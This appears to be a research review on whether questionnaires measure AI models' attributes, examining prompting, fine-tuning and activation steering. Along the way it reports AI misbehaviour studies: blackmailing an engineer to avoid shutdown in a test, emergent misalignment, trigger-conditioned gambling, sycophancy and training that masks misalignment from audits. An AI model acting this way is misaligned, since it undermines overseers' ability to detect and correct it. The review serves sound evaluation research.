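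In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, often because of verbs such as "encodes". Researchers can make the same mistake in validation studies. An experiment may show that adding a vector raises a model's extraversion score, but to conclude from this that the questionnaire measures extraversion, researchers must also assume that the vector changes extraversion.

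### Prompts that change more than the attribute

The simplest way to intervene on a model is to tell it something, but this can easily change several things at once. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed this with supermarket prices. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, whether a customer would buy each of 40 products at eleven prices, from zero to twice the regular price. They put similar questions to about a thousand Americans. People bought less as prices rose, but the model's simulated customers bought more at first and then less, so their demand curve looked like an upside-down U.

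To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in details the prompt left out. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher figures for the price the customer paid last time and the price of a competing product. These prices do tend to rise together in ordinary shops, but the experiment was supposed to change only the current price.

They trace the problem to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The product is priced at $8" could mean that an experimenter set the price or that a shop happened to charge it, and the correct answer depends on which is meant. A model that receives the same words in both cases can't answer both correctly, however capable it is. The second interpretation is a natural one because most of the model's training text describes prices that shops chose.

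*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) applies this argument to psychological measurement. A digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular person, based on a description of that person or their earlier answers. If the prompt gives the person's age as 65, the model may also infer retirement, poorer health and a different income. Zhang and Ma therefore doubt that a change in the twin's score would show the effect of age alone, and connect this doubt to Borsboom's definition.

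A persona prompt can even make an invalid test look valid. On the slang test, risk-takers scored higher only because they tended to be young. If a researcher prompts a model to answer as a woman who takes many risks, the model may answer as a young woman would, with more knowledge of slang. The score would then rise, and the researcher may take this as evidence that the test measures risk-taking. But although the prompt looks like an intervention, it has reproduced the correlation between risk-taking and youth that an intervention is supposed to remove.

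One possible answer is to specify everything that should stay constant. When Gui and Toubia specified the ages, incomes and other characteristics of simulated customers, the customers behaved more realistically. But when the prompt also gave the price of a competitor to Coca-Cola, the customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never otherwise. Mentioning the competitor had given it far too much influence on their choices. In another experiment, Gui and Toubia increased the number of personal characteristics from 14 to 30, and the model's errors first shrank and then grew.

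They had more success when they told the model about the experiment, including that the price was random and which range it came from. This reduced the errors of every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average gap between predicted and actual purchase rates fell from 53 to 40 percentage points. Fine-tuning on survey data reduced it further, to 13 points, or to 11 if the researchers described the experiment during both training and testing.

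This solution works for predicting customer behaviour but is less suitable for testing a model's own attributes. The improved prompt tells the model to act as an expert in predicting what customers will do, so its answers are forecasts about other people. Lin also warns that explicitly describing the experiment in the prompt may change the psychological process the researcher wants to simulate. If a prompt says "we have randomly increased your willingness to take risks", a riskier answer may show only that the model follows instructions.

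A prompt may change a model's answers as intended without involving the attribute being tested. Lin gives the example of "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?", which psychologists might use to create social pressure. People may agree because they want to belong or fear exclusion, whereas for a model the sentence may simply make words of agreement more likely.

Some manipulations that work on people have no effect on a model. Zhang and Ma tested digital twins on 16 effects from psychological experiments, and the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of them, depending on the model. For instance, when people are given an irrelevant number before estimating how many African countries there are, their estimates usually shift towards that number. Three of the models gave the correct number, 54, in 93% to almost 100% of cases, whatever number came first. They may simply have known the answer,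 so this doesn't show that they are immune to irrelevant numbers.

Fat-handed interventions can still be informative if researchers use more than one. Suppose a questionnaire score depends on willingness to take risks, with a slope of λ, and on confidence, with a slope of κ. One intervention raises both attributes by one unit, and the score rises by 0.6. Another raises risk-taking by one unit and confidence by half a unit, and the score rises by 0.35. Then

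λ + κ = 0.6

λ + 0.5κ = 0.35

which gives κ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. The score depends mostly on confidence, although both interventions raised risk-taking and both raised the score. The calculation works only if the two effects add up, nothing else changed, and the researcher has measured both attributes by other means.

### Different directions and extreme activations

Steering avoids some of the problems with prompts, but many vectors can change a score by the same amount. Suppose a score responds only to the first of two activations. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) both raise it by the same amount, but the second also changes the other activation by five units. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, so a very large number of vectors could have the same effect on one score but different effects on everything else.

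Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, where only a magnet reveals that one is magnetised. Similarly, researchers can distinguish two directions by trying them on tests where their effects should differ. They could calculate one direction from choices between lotteries and another from business decisions, then add each while the model answers questions about medical risks. If both affect those answers similarly, and neither changes the model's politeness or arithmetic, the case for a common attribute is much stronger than if each works only on the material it came from.

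Large doses can also push a model into states that ordinary use would practically never produce. Suppose the activation along a direction averages 10 in ordinary use, with a standard deviation of 2. Adding 2 brings an average prompt to 12, a level that about one prompt in six exceeds naturally if the values are normally distributed. Adding 20 brings it to 30, which is ten standard deviations above the average. An effect that appears only at that level shows how the model responds to an abnormal state, but is little evidence of what its normal scores measure.

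Researchers can keep α within the normal range, although even a modest change may combine with other activations in an unusual way. They can also use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Activations copied from a run in which the model chose a gamble have values that the model really produces. But that run may also have differed in topic, tone and length, and the copied activations may carry these differences, so patching may change more things at once than adjusting α does.

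### Choosing a name for what changed

Some interventions are ambiguous because the variable itself is. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses total cholesterol, which includes kinds of cholesterol that relate differently to heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind rises. Eronen raised a similar problem about impaired concentration, which may be several states under one name. Whether a variable is suitable can also depend on the study's purpose.

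Researchers choose the names of steering directions. Suppose someone takes a model's average activations on stories about gamblers, subtracts its average activations on stories about careful savers, and calls the difference "willingness to take risks". The difference could equally represent optimism, confidence, or a tendency to write like a gambler. The name affects what researchers conclude the questionnaire measures, even though steering changes the answers in the same way regardless.

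Before the experiment, the researcher can write down how the effects of the possible attributes would differ. For example, more confidence should also make the model more certain about facts, such as the height of a mountain. Judges who don't know the intended label can describe how the steered answers differ from the ordinary ones. To separate optimism from risk-taking, the researcher could ask the model to estimate its chance of winning before it chooses. If the model accepts more gambles while its estimates stay the same, it may have become more willing to take risks. If its estimates rise, its attitude to risk may not have changed, and optimism could explain a higher score on the questionnaire.

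## What happens to test scores when an attribute is trained into a model?

To train an attribute into a model, a researcher fine-tunes it on examples of the behaviour. To make a model more willing to take risks, she might write several hundred choices between a safe option and a gamble, such as a certain $50 or a 50% chance of $120, and give the gamble as the correct answer every time. The examples never mention risk or describe the model's character. After fine-tuning, she gives the model new choices, preferably of a different sort, to check that it gambles more. She then gives it the questionnaire in a fresh conversation, with none of the examples in the prompt. She repeats these steps with a second copy of the original model, using the safe option as the correct answer.

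This is close to a literal version of Borsboom's causal condition, because the same model exists at two levels of the attribute. The copies were identical before fine-tuning, so an earlier common cause, such as youth in the slang example, can't explain a difference between them.

The design meets some of the five conditions for evidence of validity better than others. The new choices provide independent evidence that the attribute has changed, and the researcher can vary the dose by changing the mix of safe and risky examples. She has less control over side effects and over how the change reaches the score, because training adjusts whatever weights help to reproduce the examples. The design also cannot show why ordinary models' scores differ, because the researcher created the differences it examines.

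### Models that call themselves risk-seeking

Jan Betley and colleagues introduced this design for language models in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models to make risky choices and then asked the models about their tendencies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that answered "Risk-seeking" when asked "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another experiment by Betley's team, in which a model trained on code with security flaws could state that it writes insecure code.

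Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated both experiments with models whose weights anyone can download. They trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on risky choices, then asked whether it preferred risk or safety, or how risk-seeking it was on a scale from 0 to 100. All its answers fitted the training, as did 85% of the answers from a larger model trained on insecure code.

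Their method of fine-tuning, called LoRA, leaves the original weights W alone and learns a small addition to them. A layer that turned an input x into Wx now produces

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

where B and A are small matrices, r is their rank and α sets the size of the addition. With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so training can push the layer's output in only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input. Bozoukov and colleagues found that an addition of this kind to one layer changed the models' self-descriptions about as much as larger additions to every layer.

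Their tables don't show how the models answered before training, which makes the 100% hard to interpret. Another result partly substitutes for that missing baseline. When they applied the change produced by the insecure-code training to the questions about risk, only about 10% of the answers were risk-seeking, so not every kind of fine-tuning produces the self-description.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) reproduced the risk result in Gemma 3 12B and found that the training had added nearly the same vector whether the model was reading about a risky choice or the battle of Trafalgar. The vector from the safe training made words such as "cautious" and "lowering" more probable.

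The self-reports could therefore have a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. A constant push towards the idea of risk could make the model more likely both to choose gambles and to use the word "risk-seeking" wherever it fits. The model might then call even a cautious pensioner risk-seeking. Asking the trained model about people, and about AI systems in general, would show whether its answer is specifically about itself.

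Self-reports also did badly when the habit was conditional. Wang and colleagues trained models to gamble if the prompt contained a certain trigger and to play safe otherwise. The models did this almost perfectly on new examples but were worse than the original model at reporting that they had such a trigger. Betley and colleagues had obtained better results on this task. Many human attributes are also conditional (a man may be careful with money and reckless on a motorbike), so the failure matters for any questionnaire in which a model describes itself in general terms.

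### Reports of known decision weights

"Risk-seeking" and "risk-averse" are only two levels of an attribute, and a model could guess between them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made guessing much harder. They invented preferences for 100 agents, many with names from fiction, each of whom chose between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a flat. The options differed on five features, and each feature had a random weight between −100 and 100. The agent always chose the option with the higher value of

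w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

where w is a feature's weight and o is how much of the feature the option has, on a common scale. Suppose that two flats differ only in natural light, with a weight of 60, and floor area, with a weight of −40. A bright, large flat with values of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 54 − 32 = 22. A darker, smaller one with values of 0.6 and 0.2 gets 36 − 8 = 28, so Macbeth buys it.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on 50 choices by each agent. The examples showed the options and the choice, but not how heavily the agent weighted each feature. The researchers then used 5,000 new choices by the models to estimate the weights the models had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they were weighting each feature. As a control, they asked the original models the same questions.

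| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and learned weights | .84 | .87 |
| Learned weights and the trained model's reports | .54 | .50 |
| Learned weights and the original model's reports | .10 | −.01 |
| Learned weights and reports after practice in reporting | .74 | .75 |

This is better evidence than the answers about risk. The weights were random, so the model could not have guessed them from common sense about flats, and its reports followed hundreds of levels rather than two. But a correlation of .54 means that the learned weights account for only 29% of the variation in reports.

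For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned the models again on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. The improvement suggests that some of the earlier error came from how the models answered the question, not from a lack of information about the weights. The highest correlation anyone has found in people on a similar task is about .80.

The preferences in this experiment belong to a persona such as Macbeth, and it is unclear whether they cause the reports. Plunkett and colleagues accept that training on choices may have separately created a disposition to give matching reports. Choices and reports would then be correlated without either measuring the other, like ice-cream sales and sunburn, which both rise in hot, sunny weather. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) adds to this worry because it found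 that the steering directions that change risk-taking differ from those that change self-reports about it.

### Reversing the training

One way to look for a common cause is to change the behaviour again and see whether the self-report changes too. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, did this with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They used emergent misalignment, a known side effect of fine-tuning in which narrow training on bad material makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned one set of models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and another on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code.

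At each stage, another model rated the harmfulness of replies to 320 provocative prompts, and the models rated themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful. Across 15 versions of the models, the two measures had a rank correlation of .79. After the trivia training, the replies' average harmfulness was .71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with .07 for the original models, and self-rated harmfulness was .62.

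After retraining, self-ratings and measured harmfulness diverged in the two smaller trivia models. Their harmfulness fell only from about .67 to .56 on average, while the largest model's fell from .80 to .18. The average self-rating across all three sizes fell to .14, so the smaller two could have averaged at most .21. The comparison is rough because harmfulness was scored on the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt. Still, a user who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have concluded that retraining had mostly worked.

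Another problem with the trivia training is that a model that has learned to give wrong answers may also answer "Are you harmless or harmful?" wrongly, which for a previously harmless model means answering "harmful". Retraining on correct answers would then reverse the self-rating even if the model had no self-knowledge. The insecure-code models are less open to this objection because nobody trained them to answer questions wrongly. Their self-ratings and their harmfulness both rose less, to .36 and .39 respectively.

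### Training on the test, or on something like it

Training a model on questionnaire answers makes a higher score much easier to get but harder to interpret. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on extreme answers to questionnaires about Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy. The Machiavellian set had only 36 items. Half of the answers in each set were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so the models could not simply learn to agree. The models then took the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire that shares no items with the training sets. The table shows their average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

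| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian answers | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic answers | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathic answers | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |

All the questionnaire scores rose, and the models' answers to moral dilemmas changed too. In dilemmas where the harmful action is wrong by any ordinary standard, the models with Machiavellian training endorsed it 54% of the time, compared with 22% for the original models.

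However, the questionnaire did not distinguish the traits. Machiavellian training raised psychopathy scores more than psychopathic training did, perhaps partly because OpenAI's usage policies forced the researchers to drop 20 psychopathy items when training its models. Lulla and colleagues point out that the same traits are correlated in people. But a correlation across people doesn't imply that raising one trait in a single respondent should raise the others. A simpler explanation is that each kind of training made the models act like a generally unpleasant character, which raised scores on all three scales.

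In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to be more or less extraverted, then measured the result in three ways. The first was a multiple-choice personality inventory. In the second, the models described what they would do in particular situations, and GPT-4o scored their answers. The third was a program, trained on essays by people, that estimates personality from writing style. Fine-tuning had a strong effect on the inventory scores and a weaker one on the other two measures. Someone who had looked only at the inventory would have overestimated how much the models' extraversion had changed.

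For emotions, the pattern was the opposite. When fine-tuned to express a particular emotion, Llama 3.1 8B did so in 73.5% of its open-ended answers but chose that emotion from a list only 46.7% of the time. When the researchers simply told the model in the prompt which emotion to have, it chose that emotion every time.

The training material may explain the difference. The personality experiment used statements that someone with or without a trait would make, much like questionnaire items. The emotion experiment used everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, which resemble open-ended answers. In both cases, the effect was larger on the test that looked more like the training material. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

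A behavioural measure can have the same problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a test by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The test puts a model in a fictional dilemma where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 did something unethical in 22% of such cases. Training on about 10,000 similar cases in which the model behaved well reduced this to 15%. Adding good ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

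Yet training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. As with teaching to the test, the low rate of misbehaviour on the test is weaker evidence of alignment than it would have been before the training.

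In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so the model has nothing to gain from acting badly. Three million tokens of this advice improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the model trained on it also did best on the audits. A blackmail rate can therefore fall because the model's conduct has improved generally or because it was trained on cases similar to the test. We can't tell which has happened just from knowing that the rate has fallen to 1%.

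### What the training has to leave out

In the more convincing experiments, the training and the test have little in common except the attribute. Plunkett's model was trained on examples of choices and tested on numerical answers. Kutasov's most useful examples contained advice, while the test measured what the model did. If the examples and the test share a format or stock phrases, a model can learn those and get the expected score without the attribute. For the same reason, a different questionnaire, such as the one Lulla and colleagues used, is a weak check after training on questionnaire answers, and the moral dilemmas were a better one.

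Training a model on good examples of an attribute doesn't guarantee that the model acquires it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models can adopt different values after identical fine-tuning if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. For example, fine-tuning on the same thousand risky choices might lead one model to prefer risk and another to maximise expected winnings. A researcher could tell them apart by offering gambles that lose money on average, which only the first model should accept.

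Scores also depend on whom the test asks about. After Anthropic trained models on documents about Claude's values, Kutasov and colleagues found that the models still answered "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" differently. The training had changed what the models said about the character Claude more than what they said about themselves. A questionnaire that asked about "Claude" could therefore make the training look more successful than one that asked about "you".

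### Implanted and ordinary attributes

Most people who test a chatbot want to know about tendencies that nobody deliberately gave it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can report such tendencies. On nine evaluations, they measured how often models misbehaved, gave in to pressure or succeeded at a task in various situations, and asked the models to predict those rates. One evaluation measured how often a model in different academic subjects abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of zero for every subject.

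The average correlation between predicted and actual rates was .04. It rose to .24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" gave .28, and other models' predictions about themselves gave .35. The predictions seem to reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave, with a flattering bias when the question is about the model itself. Larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better.

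These correlations compare situations within one model, while a personality questionnaire usually compares overall levels. A model might correctly report that it gives in too easily but fail to predict that it does so more in law than in physics. But the models also underestimated the overall level, by 19 percentage points on average. This is much worse than one would expect from the results for implanted attributes.

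Plunkett and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they asked their models about 100 new agents whose preferences they had not trained. The correlations were .46 for GPT-4o and .40 for GPT-4o mini, and rose to .71 and .70 after the models practiced reporting on the trained agents. However, a model can use common knowledge both to choose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean and to say which features matter to him. Common knowledge could not explain the results for the trained agents, because their weights were random. For the new agents, the researchers would need to check whether another model's reports predict the choices equally well, as such reports often did in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

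Training a model to report its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models learned to predict some of it, but the training altered it, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before training.

Implanted attributes may be easier for a model to report than ordinary ones because of how they are trained in. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single habit can add nearly the same vector to every computation, which could affect both the model's choices and its self-descriptions. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that an ordinary tendency, such as giving in to 30% of objections, may not be represented anywhere while the model answers a question about it. It exists only as a pattern across many conversations, and ordinary training doesn't reward a model for tracking it.

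Implanted attributes are also much more extreme. Suppose that a model trained to be safe gambles 5% of the time and rates its own riskiness at 10 out of 100, while one trained to take risks gambles 95% of the time and rates itself at 91. The rating rises by 0.9 points for each percentage point of gambling. Now suppose that ordinary models all gamble about half the time, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the same slope applies, these differences give their ratings a standard deviation of 2.7. If the wording and order of the options add independent variation with a standard deviation of 12, willingness to gamble accounts for

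2.7² / (2.7² + 12²) ≈ 5%

of the variation in ordinary ratings. The questionnaire would pass the train-then-test experiment easily and still be almost useless for comparing the models that people actually use.

The experiment would be more informative if the training changed the models less. Researchers could train copies of a model to gamble in 45%, 50% or 55% of new choices, mix the examples into the much broader material that developers normally use, and check whether the questionnaire scores rank the copies correctly.

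## What happens to test scores when a model's activations are steered?

Steering lets a researcher make the same internal change while a model fills in a questionnaire and while it performs a task, but she first has to find a vector that changes the right attribute.

To build one for willingness to take risks, she runs the model on prompts that encourage gambling and records its activations at a chosen layer, often at the last token of the prompt. She does the same with prompts that encourage caution, averages the activations in each condition, and subtracts:

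v = h̄(risk) − h̄(caution)

If a layer had only three activations, averaging (2, 5, 1) under the risky prompts and (1, 5, 3) under the cautious ones, v would be (1, 0, −2). The second activation cancels out because its average is the same in both conditions, as does anything else the two sets of prompts share, such as their language. Any other difference between them remains in v, so if the risky prompts also mention larger numbers, v will partly represent large numbers.

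During the test, the researcher adds αv to the model's activations. If v is (1, 0, −2) and α is 0.5, activations of (1, 4, 2) become (1.5, 4, 1). Researchers usually rescale v to a standard length and often run the test at both +α and −α. The difference between the two scores is called the swing. Because almost any large change to the activations could disturb a model's answers, researchers also run the test with random vectors of the same length and check whether v has a bigger effect.

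Much of the work on personality builds on persona vectors, a version of this method that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025. They averaged a model's activations over replies in which it showed a trait. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) describes Chen's targets as a few undesirable traits, such as "evil", hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A second language model rated how strongly the text expressed each trait. Chen's team found that the effect of steering depended on the layer, and their results suggest that steering combines well with fine-tuning.

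A judge's ratings of ordinary replies are only half of a validation experiment. To learn what a questionnaire measures, researchers also have to give it to the model under the same steering.

### Side effects and the random comparison

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering a model towards one behaviour changes others. They steered three small open models towards about fifty behaviours, one at a time, and a separate model scored the replies from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours. Steering towards one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, or 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. In the smallest model, steering towards taking initiative changed 36 others.

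The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions moved scores by only about 0.007. A vector for talkativeness would therefore easily move scores more than random directions on many tests that have nothing to do with talkativeness. A stricter comparison would use vectors built the same way for other attributes.

About 64% of the variation in these effects followed one pattern, in which replies became either fuller and more forthcoming or shorter. Some of the 67 behaviours overlap by definition, such as thoroughness and depth of explanation, but the main pattern in unsteered text explained only about a tenth of the variation, so steering itself seems to produce most of the shared change. This is a problem for personality research in particular, because a judge would probably rate longer, more forthcoming replies as more extraverted.

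Researchers often check for side effects by calculating the cosine between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Ong and colleagues found that such measures of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. The cosine is the same whichever direction comes first, but the side effects often depend on which direction is used for steering. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

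### Risk questionnaires and risky choices

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* comes closest to the experiment a causal realist would want. Rafal Kocielnik's team steered four open models of seven or eight billion parameters while the models answered two questionnaires and, separately, while they played two games. The games were the Columbia Card Task, in which the player decides how many cards to turn over, and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which the player decides how many times to pump a balloon. In both, going further can bring a larger reward but risks a loss.

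One questionnaire, DOSPERT, contains direct questions about willingness to do risky things. The other, the 44-item Big Five Inventory, hardly concerns risk, so the team scored it for high openness and extraversion with low conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, the profile that tends to go with risk-taking in people.

The team built directions in nine ways, which fall into four families:

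- Task instructions told the model to take or avoid risk in a particular game, for example "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible".
- The model's own choices supplied directions without any description of risk. The team contrasted game boards on which the model would turn over many cards with boards on which it would turn over few.
- Risk dispositions described a kind of person, such as someone who seeks thrills or puts a big share of their income into a speculative stock.
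- Big Five profiles described someone as curious, outgoing and so on, without mentioning risk.

At the standard dose, steering shifted the activations by one standard deviation of their ordinary variation along the direction, so the shift was not extreme. The team read the probabilities of the possible answers directly and compared each swing with the swings produced by steering along eight random directions in the same model. They counted an effect only if the swing went the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average. The table counts combinations of method, model and test, and gives median swings in standard deviations of the random swings.

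| Source of the direction | Effects on behaviour | Median | Effects on self-report | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on the Big Five |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | weak and inconsistent | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions and Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 31 of 40 | 6.6 and 8.9 |

Steering with directions derived from descriptions of people changed the models' self-reports but not their behaviour. The average effects of these directions on behaviour stayed between 0.0 and 1.3, even at doses up to eight times the standard one. A researcher who had used only the questionnaires would have concluded that the models had become more willing to take risks.

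Only the task instructions moved both outputs, so they offered the best hope of a common cause. But "flip as many cards as possible" also asks for a large number. To find out how much such cues mattered, the team built twelve further directions for surface features, including quantities, task wording, answer format and a tendency to endorse the questionnaires' items. They then removed these from the steering vectors. For a surface direction q of length 1, the calculation is

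v′ = v − (v·q)q

If v is (3, 4) and q is (1, 0), then v·q is 3, and subtracting 3q from v leaves v′ = (0, 4), which has no component along q. After this subtraction, directions from the task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, with a 95% interval of 18% to 47%. The remaining effect was not distinguishable from that of random directions at any dose. Directions from the models' own choices kept 74% of their effect.

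Taking a risk in these games means choosing a larger number, so correcting for quantity may have removed part of a real preference for risk. The team acknowledges that the cues could express part of the intended policy. A game in which the riskier choice is the smaller number would separate a preference for risk from a preference for larger numbers.

Steering with the directions from the models' own choices had an enormous effect on behaviour and almost none on self-report. This looks like the best evidence against the questionnaires, but the directions may have captured favourable odds instead of willingness to take risks. Someone who had become more willing to take risks should turn over more cards and also pump the balloon further, yet the directions kept only 7% of their effect when the team switched to the other game. The team built the directions from a contrast between boards, and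 a player with an unchanging attitude to risk turns over more cards when the odds are good. If the directions did capture the odds, steering made the models play as though the board were better, which would not be expected to change their answers about willingness.

No direction clearly changed willingness to take risks across both games, so the study doesn't show that the questionnaires are invalid measures of it. The study also provides no evidence that they are valid measures of it. It does show that scores on both questionnaires change with how a model describes itself. Directions from trait descriptions kept about two thirds of their effect on self-report after the team removed the surface features, so the match in wording between descriptions and items doesn't explain the whole effect. By Borsboom's definition, DOSPERT could be valid for a tendency to describe oneself as a risk-taker,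 though few people would give it to a chatbot to measure that.

Separate causes would also explain why the directions for behaviour and for self-report were nearly perpendicular. A direction for one output kept 92% to 102% of its effect after the team removed everything it shared with the directions for the other. Steering can even make a model describe itself as more cautious while it makes riskier choices.

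The team came closest to studying ordinary variation in scores when they removed directions from the model's activations at every layer, not just from the steering vector. Removing the twelve surface features eliminated the effect of steering on self-report, while removing random directions left 99% of it. But the removal also changed the answers of unsteered models. It may simply have interfered with their ability to give a numerical answer, so the result doesn't explain why one model ordinarily scores higher than another.

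The four models are small by current standards, and each choice in the games was a single decision. A larger model's self-descriptions might be more closely related to its choices.

### Extraversion as a direction

Frising and Balcells used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and built directions for all five Big Five traits from fictional characters. They had the model answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 characters, including Hamlet and Hermione Granger, with a short explanation of every answer. The explanations then served as descriptions in new prompts, and the researchers recorded the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions in that character. For each trait, they fitted

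s = w·a + b

where s is a trait score, a is the average of the activations for characters with that score, and b is a constant. The weights w give the steering direction. Unlike a contrast between two conditions, this uses the whole range of scores.

Frising and Balcells tested the direction for extraversion by showing the model ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and asking it to pick the five that fitted best. With the best version of the direction, the choices moved steadily from one extreme to the other as the steering strength increased. This format is useful because a model that has to pick exactly five statements can't raise its score by agreeing with everything.

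The evidence is still circular. The trait scores that defined the direction came from the same model's questionnaire answers, and five of the ten statements came from that questionnaire. Frising and Balcells also looked for changes in open-ended replies, such as an account of a difficult decision, and saw very little. They did not score these replies, so they could have missed a small change. The model chose more extraverted statements, but without a measurable effect outside the questionnaire, we can't say that it became more extraverted.

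When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no effect, and the model kept choosing the statements that fitted the description. This result leaves open what the direction represents. The direction might affect which character the model assumes when the prompt doesn't specify one. It might also represent a trait that influences the model's ordinary answers but is masked when the prompt assigns a character. A shy actor would likewise answer as an extravert if a director told her to play one, even if her shyness influenced her ordinary answers.

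### Directions that resemble human correlations

People who report more loneliness tend to report lower life satisfaction and more negative emotion. If a model represents these attributes in the same way, its direction for loneliness should point away from its direction for life satisfaction and roughly the same way as its direction for negative emotion. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested this for sixteen attributes. Their human data came from 272 Taiwanese university students who completed seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, emotion, personality and loneliness.

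For each attribute, the researchers wrote prompts containing a complete set of answers to the seven questionnaires. They set the answers for that attribute to the maximum or the minimum and filled in the rest at random. The model then answered everyday questions as the person who gave those answers, such as how they spend a weekend. The researchers took the difference between the model's average activations in the two conditions as the direction for that attribute. Randomising the other answers is a clear improvement on using stories about gamblers and savers, because it keeps the prompt from mixing attributes that usually go together into the same vector.

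Hsu and colleagues calculated the cosine for each of the 120 pairs of the sixteen directions and correlated these cosines with the students' correlations for the same pairs. Among models trained to follow instructions, the result was .66 for Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion weights, .42 for Qwen 2.5 with seven billion, and .37 for Llama 3 with eight billion. None of the seven models without this training exceeded .14. The .66 comes from the layer that gave the best match, and a layer fixed in advance gave .51, which is still substantial. Similarity between the wordings of the items explained almost none of the match.

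This is at least the outline of a nomological network inside a model. Cronbach and Meehl might have counted it as evidence that the directions are correctly named. A causal realist would see only a pattern of similarity. The model could have learned from novels and surveys that lonely people tend to be unhappy, and that knowledge would produce the same geometry whether or not any of the sixteen attributes applied to the model itself.

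The models' answers also didn't seem to depend on this geometry. In the main task, Hsu and colleagues gave each model one student's answers to one questionnaire and had it predict the student's answers to the others. The larger models reproduced the human correlations and usually exaggerated them. The 14-billion-weight Qwen without instruction training exaggerated them by about 28%, although its directions had almost none of the human structure (.13).

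Steering could have shown that the directions matter, but the results were weak. The researchers added each of sixteen directions in turn and measured how much the answers changed on each of the sixteen scales. They then corrected every entry in the resulting table:

M′ᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ − (mean of row i) − (mean of column j) + (overall mean)

If a direction raises all answers by 0.3, perhaps because it makes the model more likely to give high numbers, the correction cancels that rise and leaves only the effect specific to each pair. In one run on Llama 3 8B, these effects correlated with the human correlations at .28, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = .009). But that correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation, and another run on the same model gave a weaker result. These directions also came from a regression on the students' scores. With the kind of direction that had produced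 the geometry, the correlation was .14 and could easily have been chance.

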